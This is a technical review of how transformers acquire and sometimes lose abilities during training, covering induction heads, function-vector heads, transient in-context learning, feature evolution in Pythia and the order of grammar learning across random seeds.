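A long context can cause a plateau even when the rule is simple. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on cellular automata. These are rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Longer rows lengthened the plateau, and with 512 cells no model made progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores at the correct positions, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps at any length. The number of colours and the number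 of possible rules did not affect the plateau.

Sparser patterns aren't always harder to learn. In another of their tasks, each output was 0 or 1 depending on whether a hidden subset of the input bits contained an even or odd number of ones. With 16 input bits, subsets of about 8 were the hardest to learn. One reason may be that there are 12,870 ways to choose 8 bits out of 16 but only 560 ways to choose 3.

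### Do the same causes act in natural-language training?

The most direct evidence also comes from Baherwani and colleagues, who made some simple skills appear early in Pythia by inserting attention patterns from the next checkpoint. This suggests that the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns, but doesn't show why they took so long to develop. They note that natural text has no single correct attention pattern, which makes it hard to isolate the effects of context length and sparsity. Their Pythia models had at most 410 million parameters.

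Minegishi and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers, joins examples to their labels mainly in its early layers and attends to the labels in later ones, as their small model does. But they examined GPT-2 XL only after training, so their result doesn't show when the circuit formed.

A plateau in language-model training can also have an unrelated cause. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), the loss reliably levelled off around the end of warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises. Larger learning rates produced higher loss spikes. The paper attributes both effects to steps that are too large for a sharply curved part of the loss surface. Longer warm-up should help with this kind of plateau, while repetition or a shorter context should help with one caused by slow attention. Training otherwise identical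 models with each of these changes and recording when the same heads form would help separate the two causes.

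## Induction heads and other skills that appear suddenly in language models

Induction heads also form during ordinary language-model training, where they are the most studied example of a sudden change. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked 34 transformers over one training run each. The smallest had a single attention-only layer, and the largest had 40 layers and about 13 billion parameters.

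### The induction bump

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at two positions in a text:

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

A model that makes good use of its context predicts the 500th token better than the 50th, so its score is negative. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses grew abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The gap was below 0.15 nats before this window and stayed at about 0.4 nats afterward (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A gap of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. The final gap was about the same in small and large models.

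Induction heads formed in the same window. To find them, Olsson and colleagues showed the models a random sequence of tokens twice, so that the models could not rely on memorised phrases, and looked for heads that attended to the right earlier token and raised its probability. The training loss also had a small bump in this window, the only place where its fall sped up. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning, which makes sense because the standard circuit needs heads in two layers.

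Predictions for individual tokens changed as a copying rule would suggest. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". General improvement would not explain this decline.

The timing alone doesn't show that induction heads caused the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make the heads easier to form. In the "smeared key" version, the key at position j also contains some of the key before it:

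new kⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

The model learns α separately for each head, and σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. A single head can now find tokens by what came before them, without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that the lack of a way to match on the preceding token had been holding back in-context learning, but weaker evidence that induction heads account for all of it afterwards, since smeared keys could also help other circuits.

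### The evidence at different model sizes

The most direct test is to remove induction heads from a trained model. In small attention-only models, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. Results were harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, which process each position separately, because in-context learning could also depend on interactions between MLP and attention layers. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large models. They graded their own evidence as follows.

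| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The last entry looks generous, because the coincidence in timing for the large models rests on only about 15 checkpoints. Some of these models' induction heads also did more than copy, including one that translated between English, French and German and another that matched examples of the same abstract pattern. But a few such examples aren't enough to tell how much of the models' in-context learning comes from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues also raised the possibility of a common cause, which is that the models learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction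 heads are only one of the results.

### Few-shot learning depends on other heads

"In-context learning" often means few-shot learning rather than just a falling loss. In few-shot learning, a model sees a few worked examples of a task in its prompt and then has to answer a new case. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that this ability depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output represents the task as a whole, rather than on induction heads.

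To identify heads that carry function vectors, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then inserted this average while the model read a prompt with shuffled example answers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In seven of the 12 models they studied, which had 70 million to 7 billion parameters, no head scored in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. But the two scores were correlated, so removing the strongest induction heads also removed some heads that carried function vectors.

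Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads from models with over 1 billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, provided the top function-vector heads were kept. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

This undermines the claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning in large models, but the evidence still supports part of the original account. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens more than removing function-vector heads did, although the two effects were closer in larger models. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither removal had much more effect than removing random heads. That fits poorly with the small-model results of Olsson and colleagues, though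 they used different models and a different rule for choosing heads.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads also help models learn the later, more complex function-vector mechanism. In seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and then increased gradually. Many heads that ended up carrying function vectors had started as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Testing whether induction heads help would require preventing them from forming during training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve when induction heads appeared, but most of the later improvement was gradual.

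### Syntax in masked language models

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* reports an experiment in which researchers suppressed a structure during training. They trained BERT, a 12-layer masked language model, with three random seeds and studied how its attention heads came to follow grammar. In a standard grammatical analysis, each word has a parent, the word it modifies. In "ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests". The researchers used the attention weights to guess each word's parent and calculated the share of correct guesses, called the unlabelled attachment score.

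They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. To date a sudden change in a measure f, they chose the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

The formula gives the step where the curve turns upwards most sharply over an interval Δ. It gives a step even for a smooth curve, so it can locate a transition but can't establish that one happened. Here the curves themselves show two transitions, both during a steep drop in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score jumped at the start of this drop and then levelled off, and the BLiMP score turned upwards later in the drop.

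The researchers tested whether the attention structure was necessary by adding a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

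Penalising the structure throughout training prevented the usual transitions and lowered grammatical accuracy, though accuracy stayed well above the 50% expected from guessing. Rewarding the structure throughout didn't improve grammar and made the loss much worse. The brief early penalty gave a slightly lower loss than normal training, but this advantage faded in longer runs.

When the penalty was removed after a short time, the attention structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, but after a long penalty it never formed abruptly. The worst time to remove the penalty was around step 6,000, when the penalised models were going through an early transition of their own. The researchers concluded that the model was then learning an alternative strategy that competes with the grammatical one.

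These results are stronger evidence of dependence than the order of the two transitions is. However, grammatically connected words are often close together, so the penalty may also have made it harder for the model to use nearby words for other purposes. Across ordinary runs with different seeds, a higher attachment score was not associated with better language ability.

### Random timing in Pythia

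The syntax transition came at a consistent time across three seeds. Baherwani and colleagues found much more variation in Pythia, using ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each test was a single prompt. In one, the model saw a string of numbers, then the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing number.

They counted a skill as having emerged if the correct token was the model's most likely prediction at the end of training. They defined the point of emergence as the midpoint between the first checkpoint with the correct prediction and the one before it. They first verified that models did not go back to a wrong answer, then found this point by binary search, repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints.

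Models of the same size acquired the same skill at very different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models acquired it earlier on average. This scoring rule could turn a gradual change into a jump, but the probability of the correct token also stayed very low and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints.

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues ran the prompt through the later of these two checkpoints and recorded each head's attention pattern. They then imposed each pattern on the same head in the earlier checkpoint, without changing any weights. They selected the 16 heads whose patterns raised the correct token's probability most, leaving out heads that had only begun to attend more to the first token. Imposing all 16 patterns together gave the earlier checkpoint most of the later one's improvement. The number-copying task needed at least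 two kinds of pattern, one for attending to the previous token and one for finding the token to copy.

The result held for three other tasks: repeating a word from earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people received something. In the last task, one head switched from attending to the wrong name, "John", to attending to "Mary".

The earlier models could therefore already use the relevant information once their heads attended to the right positions. But a head's attention depends on what earlier layers compute, so the patch may also have supplied what those layers had yet to learn. The researchers also chose the 16 heads using the same prompt they tested them on, which makes a large effect more likely.

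A model could learn to answer different prompts for the same task at different times within one run. In the 410-million-parameter models, the sets of 16 heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for random sets, so the prompts seem to share part of a mechanism.

The researchers saw similar jumps in their parity task, where each of 16 outputs depended on whether three input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Each jump in the overall loss came from the model learning one output. At one jump, two heads narrowed their attention at the same moment and together found the three relevant inputs. The order and timing of the jumps varied with the random seed. Adding heads lowered the final loss, possibly because each head searches for a pattern independently. This might help explain why larger Pythia models learn sooner, although they also differ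 in other ways.

### Following features through pretraining

These studies begin with a known skill or type of head. Researchers can look for changes more broadly with crosscoders, which break a model's hidden states into features. A feature is a direction that is active only on some inputs and often has a recognisable meaning, such as "plural noun". Because a crosscoder analyses several checkpoints together, researchers can follow the strength of the same feature through training.

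Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, applied this method to 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Most features that formed during training began forming around step 1,000. Some then grew abruptly and others gradually. Before this point, the loss fell quickly as the models learned how common each token and each pair of tokens was. Around step 1,000, most features also turned to point nearly at right angles to their old directions.

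Features that respond to the previous token appeared mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000 in the larger model, while most induction features appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, much later than the induction heads in Yin and Steinhardt's study. The two measures may capture different things, since a head can copy any token, while an induction feature is active only on particular repeated phrases. The crosscoder also covered just one middle layer. A general copying mechanism could form early, and the model could learn new uses for it later.

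Features can also keep changing after a skill has levelled off. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied subject–verb agreement, as in "the keys are". In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed level until training ended at 286 billion. The features that mattered early often detected particular word fragments, such as "-ans". Later ones detected broader categories, such as prepositions or nouns formed from verbs, and some of these appeared only after accuracy had stopped improving. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, shared features gradually replaced separate ones for different languages.

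In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) question whether a rise in accuracy shows when a model learned a skill. A model converts its last hidden state into token probabilities using a learned matrix called the readout. In Pythia models, this matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, roughly steps 500 to 1,600. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". When He and colleagues applied the readout from the end of training to the same hidden state, the model preferred "are".

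They also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the gap between the information in the hidden states and what the model could use in its predictions closed sooner, with little effect on the final loss. They trained each model only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, agreement accuracy first rises while the readout is reorganising, and this rise may partly reflect the model learning to use information already in its hidden states.

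### How checkpoint spacing limits the evidence

Many of these dates, including those for induction heads, the first features and the new readout, fall near step 1,000 of Pythia's training. This may be partly due to when the checkpoints were saved. Pythia's public checkpoints are at powers of two up to step 512, then at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. Changes at steps 600 and 1,800 could both appear as differences from the step 1,000 checkpoint, though the second happened three times as far into training. The learning rate's warm-up also ends at about step 1,430, which could be another common cause of several changes.

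A jump between two checkpoints only puts an upper limit on how long the change took. In Pythia, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are separated by about 2 billion tokens of training. For a skill that appears at step 100,000, this interval is 1% of the training so far, so the change is sudden even on a logarithmic axis. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, however, the amount of training doubles, so a fairly gradual change could fit between the two checkpoints.

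Widely spaced checkpoints can also distort comparisons between early and late training. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Features have life history. And we should care* that in two Pythia models, features formed and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. They used checkpoints at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. A feature that forms at step 45,000 and disappears by step 75,000 would not be counted. The longer gaps later in training hide more such features, so the true difference in speed may be smaller.

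Their evidence for early formation is firmer for features that last. They identified about 50 persistent features in each model, and 73% of those in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one were already present at step 1,000. Removing all the persistent features from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90 nats, compared with 0.57 for a similar number of less persistent ones. But there was no checkpoint between steps 0 and 1,000, so we can't tell from the data whether these features appeared together or one by one. About a third were already weakly active before training began.

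## Abilities that appear and later fade

A network can also lose an ability during training. An ability is transient if it rises well above its starting level and later falls back within one run, while the data distribution stays the same and the training loss keeps falling.

Other kinds of decline can look like transience. Networks often lose old skills when their training data change, so a test for transience has to keep the data distribution fixed. This is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become its training data. Overfitting makes a model worse on new examples of the kind it trained on, whereas a model losing a transient ability can keep improving on them. The decline then shows only on a test that distinguishes one way of solving the task from another.

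An apparent decline may also be a fluctuation in the score. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models that first trained on an artificial language. At step 10,000, one model that had trained on the artificial language scored 2.93 points higher than its ordinary counterpart on the BLiMP grammar benchmark, but averaged over six checkpoints it scored 0.28 points lower. A convincing decline should therefore last for several checkpoints and recur with other random seeds.

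### From the prompt to memory

The best-known transient ability is in-context learning. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by a ninth for the model to label. The model could solve every training sequence with either of two strategies. It could find a match among the eight images, three of which belonged to the same class as the ninth, and copy its label. It could also memorise the label of each class, which stayed the same throughout training. This second strategy is called in-weights learning.

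To test for in-context learning, the researchers showed images from two classes and randomly assigned them the labels 0 and 1 in each sequence, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose and then gradually fell, while the training loss continued to decrease and in-weights learning slowly improved. An earlier study in the same setting stopped training after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so its results showed no decline. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

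In-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly with more classes or a wider network, but adding layers had no consistent effect. Making some classes much more common than others, as some words are in text, delayed the peak and slowed the decline. When the imbalance was too large, in-context learning never appeared.

L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared parameters, could remove the decline for as long as the runs lasted. This suggests the in-context solution needs smaller weights. However, the regularised models learned little or nothing in their weights, and too strong a penalty brought the decline back. Penalising only the MLP layers or the image encoder also helped, but penalising only the attention layers didn't. Since other research suggests that MLP layers store memorised information, Singh and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the two strategies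 compete inside the network.

### Strategies that share parts

Competition could explain why in-context learning fades, but not why it appears at all. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied this question in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. There were 12,800 classes, and the model saw only two labelled images before the one it had to label.

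In its final strategy, the model used its memory to choose between the labels in the prompt, rather than relying on memory alone. The researchers call this context-constrained in-weights learning. When the correct label was missing from the prompt, the model gave it only 0.08% of the time. When the correct label was present but attached to the wrong image, the model preferred it to the other label 98.7% of the time.

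At first, the model's two layers formed an induction circuit, in which first-layer heads attended from each label to the image before it. Later, the first-layer heads attended from each label to itself, and the second-layer heads attended to the label that had been paired with the query's class during training. The copying step hardly changed.

To locate the switch, the researchers replaced the second layer of every checkpoint with the one from the end of training. After the initial plateau, in-context learning rose and fell almost as it had without the replacement. When they instead held the first layer fixed at an earlier checkpoint, behaviour hardly changed after that checkpoint. The switch therefore happened in the first layer.

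The shared second layer helps explain why in-context learning appears at all. When labels changed with every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, the model got stuck on a long plateau. It learned quickly when given the second layer from a finished ordinary run. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers also tried second layers from a run in which in-context learning was useless. Layers saved between about 10 and 32 million training sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. The final strategy did not depend on in-context learning, since it formed at about the usual time even when the researchers prevented in-context learning by stopping the first layer from attending to previous tokens.

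Their mathematical model combines this cooperation with competition. With single numbers in place of its vectors, the loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + μ](1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

The product abc represents in-context learning and dbc represents the final strategy, so the two share b and c. The last term penalises having both a and d. If μ is positive, even perfect in-context learning leaves some loss. In the full model, d is a longer vector than the others and takes longer to learn. In-context learning first comes close to its target during training, and then d grows and a returns to zero. If μ = 0, in-context learning is as good as the final strategy and remains because it forms first.

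In ordinary training, the matching image in the prompt is a different drawing of the same character, which may make the match imperfect. When the researchers used the identical image instead, in-context learning persisted in the small model and showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer one. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports a related effect in fine-tuning, where in-context learning faded quickly when the prompt examples were random but held steady or improved when they were similar to the target.

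### A changing balance between loss and complexity

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains transience without referring to particular circuits. The researchers trained transformers to predict the next output in a series of input-output pairs related by y = t·x plus noise. The vector t, called the task, came from a fixed set of M tasks.

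A model can estimate t directly from the examples by ridge regression, a standard method that also works on new tasks. It can instead memorise the M training tasks and average them, giving more weight to those that better fit the examples. Memorisation is more accurate on the training tasks but less accurate on new ones.

A Bayesian learner with n examples prefers ridge regression roughly as long as

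(λ_mem − λ_ridge) ln n > n(ℓ_ridge − ℓ_mem)

where ℓ is the loss and λ the local learning coefficient (LLC). The advantage of simplicity grows only with ln n, while the cost of a higher loss grows with n. For example, if the complexity gap is 20 and the loss gap is 0.01, the preference switches at about 20,000 examples. With a loss gap of 0.001, it switches at about 250,000.

As the number of tasks, M, increases, the loss gap should shrink and memorisation should become more complex. Carroll and colleagues therefore expected models trained on few tasks to memorise them directly, models trained on more tasks to learn ridge regression before memorising, and models trained on very many to keep using ridge regression. Their experimental results matched these predictions. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again, while with 362 or more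 it stayed low. The estimated LLC of the memorising models also rose above that of ridge regression at around the number of tasks where transience began.

But the formula applies to Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. It also implies that models always end up memorising, whereas transformers trained on many tasks kept using ridge regression until training ended. Carroll and colleagues could not tell whether this was because training was too short, the models lacked capacity, or gradient descent follows a different rule.

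### Do experiments separate the explanations?

In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains. They described each model as a mixture of four algorithms. Two inferred the next state from counts of single states or pairs of states in the sequence, and the other two used the same counts to retrieve similar chains from training. With 64 training chains, inference from pairs became dominant and then slowly gave way to retrieval from pairs, which was more accurate on the training chains but less accurate on new ones.

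The mixture's weights were fitted using only the training chains, yet they predicted the rise and fall of performance on new chains. This is good evidence that the mixture describes the model's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why one algorithm forms before another.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, offer an explanation that doesn't involve circuits. They applied kernel regression, a method with fixed features, to the linear regression task. As the number of examples grows, the method learns increasingly complex polynomial parts of the memorising solution. The parts up to degree three come close to ridge regression, so on this account generalising to new tasks is an early, incomplete form of memorisation. Their experiments used up to 50,000 examples, and they used theory to extend the curves to 10¹².

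| Explanation | Why the general strategy comes first | Why it fades |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | It is quick to learn and uses parts of the final strategy | The final strategy has lower loss and needs the same first-layer heads |
| Loss and complexity | It is simpler | Its higher loss matters more as training continues |
| Competing algorithms | It forms before the best retrieval algorithm | Retrieval fits the training data better |
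| Incomplete memorisation | It consists of the simpler parts of memorisation | The model learns the remaining parts |

The identical-image experiment fits the first three explanations because it removes the final strategy's advantage in loss. The layer-exchange experiment gives direct evidence for shared parts in the character task, but the kernel result suggests that transience can occur without them. Turnbull and Simon also delayed memorisation in transformers by removing complex statistical patterns from the training tasks without changing the number of tasks. This result supports their account, but it could also fit Carroll and colleagues' account if the change narrowed the loss gap or made memorisation more complex.

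The effect of width is less clear. Wider networks kept in-context learning for longer in the character task, but Park and colleagues found that a network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains for inference from pairs to appear. Perhaps extra width reduces competition in the first task and mainly speeds up memorisation in the second. None of these experiments tests all the explanations on the same runs. Measuring the LLC of the character model before and after its switch would be a useful start, because Carroll and colleagues' account predicts an increase.

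### Declines in language models

Some small language models lose abilities too. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports that the highest induction score of any head in Pythia-70M fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens of training. This result comes from one run, and the score measures attention on repeated random tokens, so it doesn't show how much in-context learning the model lost on ordinary text.

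*Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) tracked a grammatical rule in a model with 11.5 million parameters. After "Sue cried because", the model should prefer "she" to "he". When the model trained on web text, its accuracy on such prompts reached 94% by step 925 but was near zero by step 3,500, although the data distribution had not changed. The rule survived in all nine runs on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories where "she" follows female names much more often than in web text. The rule also appeared and then declined in the smaller Pythia models, but not in those with 410 million parameters or more.

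In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) measured how much a model's word probabilities improved a statistical prediction of human reading times, since people tend to read a word more slowly when it is less predictable. In Pythia, the improvement peaked at around 2 billion training tokens and then declined or levelled off, although the models kept getting better at predicting text.

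The fit to reading times peaked as induction heads and heads that follow grammatical structure formed. In some smaller models trained for the study, these heads formed at about 64 million tokens, and the peak came correspondingly early. The pattern held for three of four sets of reading data. Removing individual heads afterwards had no consistent effect. Suppressing grammatical attention throughout training usually improved the final fit, while suppressing copying gave mixed results. Neither reliably prevented the decline.

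This decline may happen because the model gets better at predicting words, rather than because it loses a skill. Earlier research cited by Aoyama and Wilcox found that larger models predict rare words and names too well to match human readers.

### What remains after the behaviour fades

Someone who tested only the final checkpoint of the character model would conclude that it had never learned to use new labels from the prompt, and would see nothing in the loss curve to suggest otherwise. A temporary failure is just as easy to miss. In Pythia-160M, accuracy at identifying which of two people received something fell below chance and then recovered, a U-shaped pattern also seen in children's learning. Meanwhile, the average loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000, according to *Copying Before Suppression*.

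A test at the end of training can't show how much of a lost ability's mechanism remains. Much of the mechanism for in-context learning remained in the character model. The second layer from the end of training still supported the ability when the researchers combined it with a first layer from the right period of training. In a variant with MLP layers and fewer images per class, in-context learning faded and later returned without any intervention.

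Less of the pronoun rule remained in the model. Li and Sreedhar argue that a growing preference for "he" displaced the rule rather than erasing it, partly because the model still answered correctly after "Tom cried because". But a model that always preferred "he" would also pass that test. Information about the name's gender also faded towards chance at the point where the model had to choose a pronoun. Adding examples of the rule to the web text, at up to three times their density in TinyStories, did not restore the behaviour.

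## The order of learning in networks and in children

A sequence of stages in one training run could be an accident of that run. Separately trained networks can be similar in the order in which they learn skills, when they learn them, and the abilities they end up with. Each of these is a separate claim, and the evidence is strongest for a common order. Developmental psychologists have to make the same distinctions with children, who tend to learn things in a similar order but at different ages.

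### Grammar in a similar order

In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021), Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues compared models on BLiMP, whose sentence pairs test 67 points of grammar. At each checkpoint, they correlated one model's 67 accuracies with another's. The accuracies of four small GPT-2 models that differed only in their seeds were very highly correlated by step 10,000, when the models still predicted text poorly. Changing the training text made more difference than changing the seed, but this difference shrank as training continued.

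Models of different sizes learn at different speeds, so Choshen and colleagues compared them at the same perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rather than after the same number of training steps. Compared this way, two sizes of GPT-2 had a correlation above 0.9. This is evidence that models learn in a common order, but the method removes any difference in timing. Models with similar average accuracy generally had similar strengths and weaknesses, even when their architectures differed. The exception was the 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it and isn't a neural network.

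Part of the correlation may come from the benchmark. A model that used only word frequencies scored 100% on seven of the 67 points and 0% on eight. Any two models that learn word frequencies early will tend to have similar results on these 15 points.

Evanson, Lakretz and King measured the order more directly in *Language acquisition* (2023). They trained 48 GPT-2 models with different seeds and recorded when each reached 90% of its final accuracy on each of 64 language tests. The average correlation between two models' rankings of the tests was 0.74, so the order was similar but not identical across models.

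### Simple statistics first

Different networks may learn patterns in the same order because some patterns are simpler than others. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, 2024) tested this by editing images of one class so that their average pixel values and the correlations between pixels matched those of another class. Early in training, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. Later in training, networks relied less on these simple statistics.

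Belrose and colleagues also tested Pythia models on artificial text. One kind of text matched only the frequencies of single tokens in the training data, and another also matched the frequencies of pairs. The loss reached its first low point earlier on the single-token text. The random seed had very little effect on the loss curves.

Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended the idea to larger combinations of tokens. They made approximate copies of TinyStories that kept only interactions among at most 3, 9 or 33 tokens, and tested a BERT-style model on these copies while it trained on the original stories. The model stopped improving much on the 3-token copy after about 10,000 steps and on the 9-token copy after about 30,000, but it was still improving on the 33-token copy at 100,000.

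Their five BERT runs started from the same initial parameters, so they are little evidence of how results differ between seeds. Rende and colleagues found the same order in a GPT-style model whose loss fell in a single decline. A model can therefore learn simple patterns before complex ones without visible plateaus in its loss.

### How closely the timing agrees

The largest comparison of timing is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which covers ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes. It uses summary statistics of the parameters to divide each run into five phases.

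In the 160-million-parameter models, the phases changed at about steps 2,000, 18,000, 61,000 and 100,000, with a standard deviation across seeds of at most 1,600 steps. Timing varied more between model sizes, and the average step of the second change ranged from 18,000 to 42,000. The 410-million-parameter runs also varied from seed to seed, even after van der Wal and colleagues left out two unusual ones.

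All the runs had the same learning-rate schedule, which may have helped keep the phases aligned. Models that go through the same broad phases can still differ in when they learn particular skills. Baherwani and colleagues found that Pythia models of these sizes learned to answer individual prompts at very different times.

### Different abilities at the end

Similar accuracy can hide different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa:

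κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two models agree on 62.5% of questions and would agree on 25% by chance, κ is 0.5. On two sets of science questions, κ was about 0.7 around step 1,000, possibly because the models all began with the same wrong default answers, and ended at about 0.5. Two of the ten largest models had spikes in their loss and ended with clearly lower accuracy than the rest.

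Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found larger differences. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the models split into one cluster that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly failed. Successful runs first appeared once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. The share of successful runs then rose fairly gradually with size.

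A gradual change in the chance of success can look like a jump. Suppose failed training runs score 0% and successful ones score 100%, and increasing the model's size raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%. The average score rises by ten points, but the most common score goes from 0% to 100%. Someone who trained one model of each size might see a jump, no change or a decline.

Zhao and colleagues also studied Qwen2.5, a pretrained model with 0.5 billion parameters. They gave its last attention layer and output layer new random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 runs scored near zero because they didn't give answers in the required format. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, the level of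 guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

These runs shared most of their pretrained parameters, so they probably vary less than 80 models trained from scratch would. But Zhao and colleagues also trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. Across random seeds, most six-layer models learned a rule based on sentence structure and scored 100% on new kinds of sentence, while the others learned a rule based on word order and scored 0%. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

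A network can also settle on a wrong preference early and keep it. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained OPT, a language model designed by Meta, on 100 million words and compared its preferences early and late in training on the 67 points of grammar in BLiMP.

| Preference early in training | Preference late in training | Points of grammar |
|---|---|---|
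| Right | Right | 34 |
| Wrong | Right | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 |

Only one of the 24 persistent errors had been corrected by the last five checkpoints. Manna and colleagues used a change-point method, which finds the step that best divides a curve into two periods with different averages. On average, the change came at about step 5,500 of 30,800 for the persistent errors and about step 7,400 for the points that were right from early on. The model therefore formed its lasting errors about as early as its lasting correct preferences.

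Their explanation is that the model first learns which words often follow each other, and that these pairs sometimes make the wrong sentence more likely. For example, the model should give "Patrick is irritating to talk to" a higher probability than "Patrick is about to talk to". But "about" follows "is" roughly 649 times as often as "irritating" does, and the second sentence only becomes ungrammatical at its end.

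Manna and colleagues judged by hand that this explanation fitted 12 of the 14 persistent errors they considered fair tests. They excluded ten others because the sentences were poorly matched or the model's preference was weak. The explanation is plausible, since Belrose and colleagues also found that models learn pair frequencies early, but it still needs a test with a word-pair model. It is also unclear whether longer training would correct the errors.

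### A fixed order with random timing

Skills can appear in the same order even when their timing differs greatly. If one run is slower than another at everything, it learns each skill later but in the same order. If one skill requires another, the required skill always comes first, even if the timing of both varies at random.

Even independent skills can have a fixed order if the times they typically take to learn differ enough. In the two-factor model, suppose the starting product varies between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵ depending on the seed. A skill of strength 1 reaches its halfway point after 5.8 to 8.1 units of time, and a skill of strength 0.5 after 10.8 to 15.4. The timing of each varies by about 40%, but the stronger skill always comes first. If the second skill instead has strength 0.9, its range is 6.3 to 8.9, which overlaps the first skill's range, so the order can depend on the seed.

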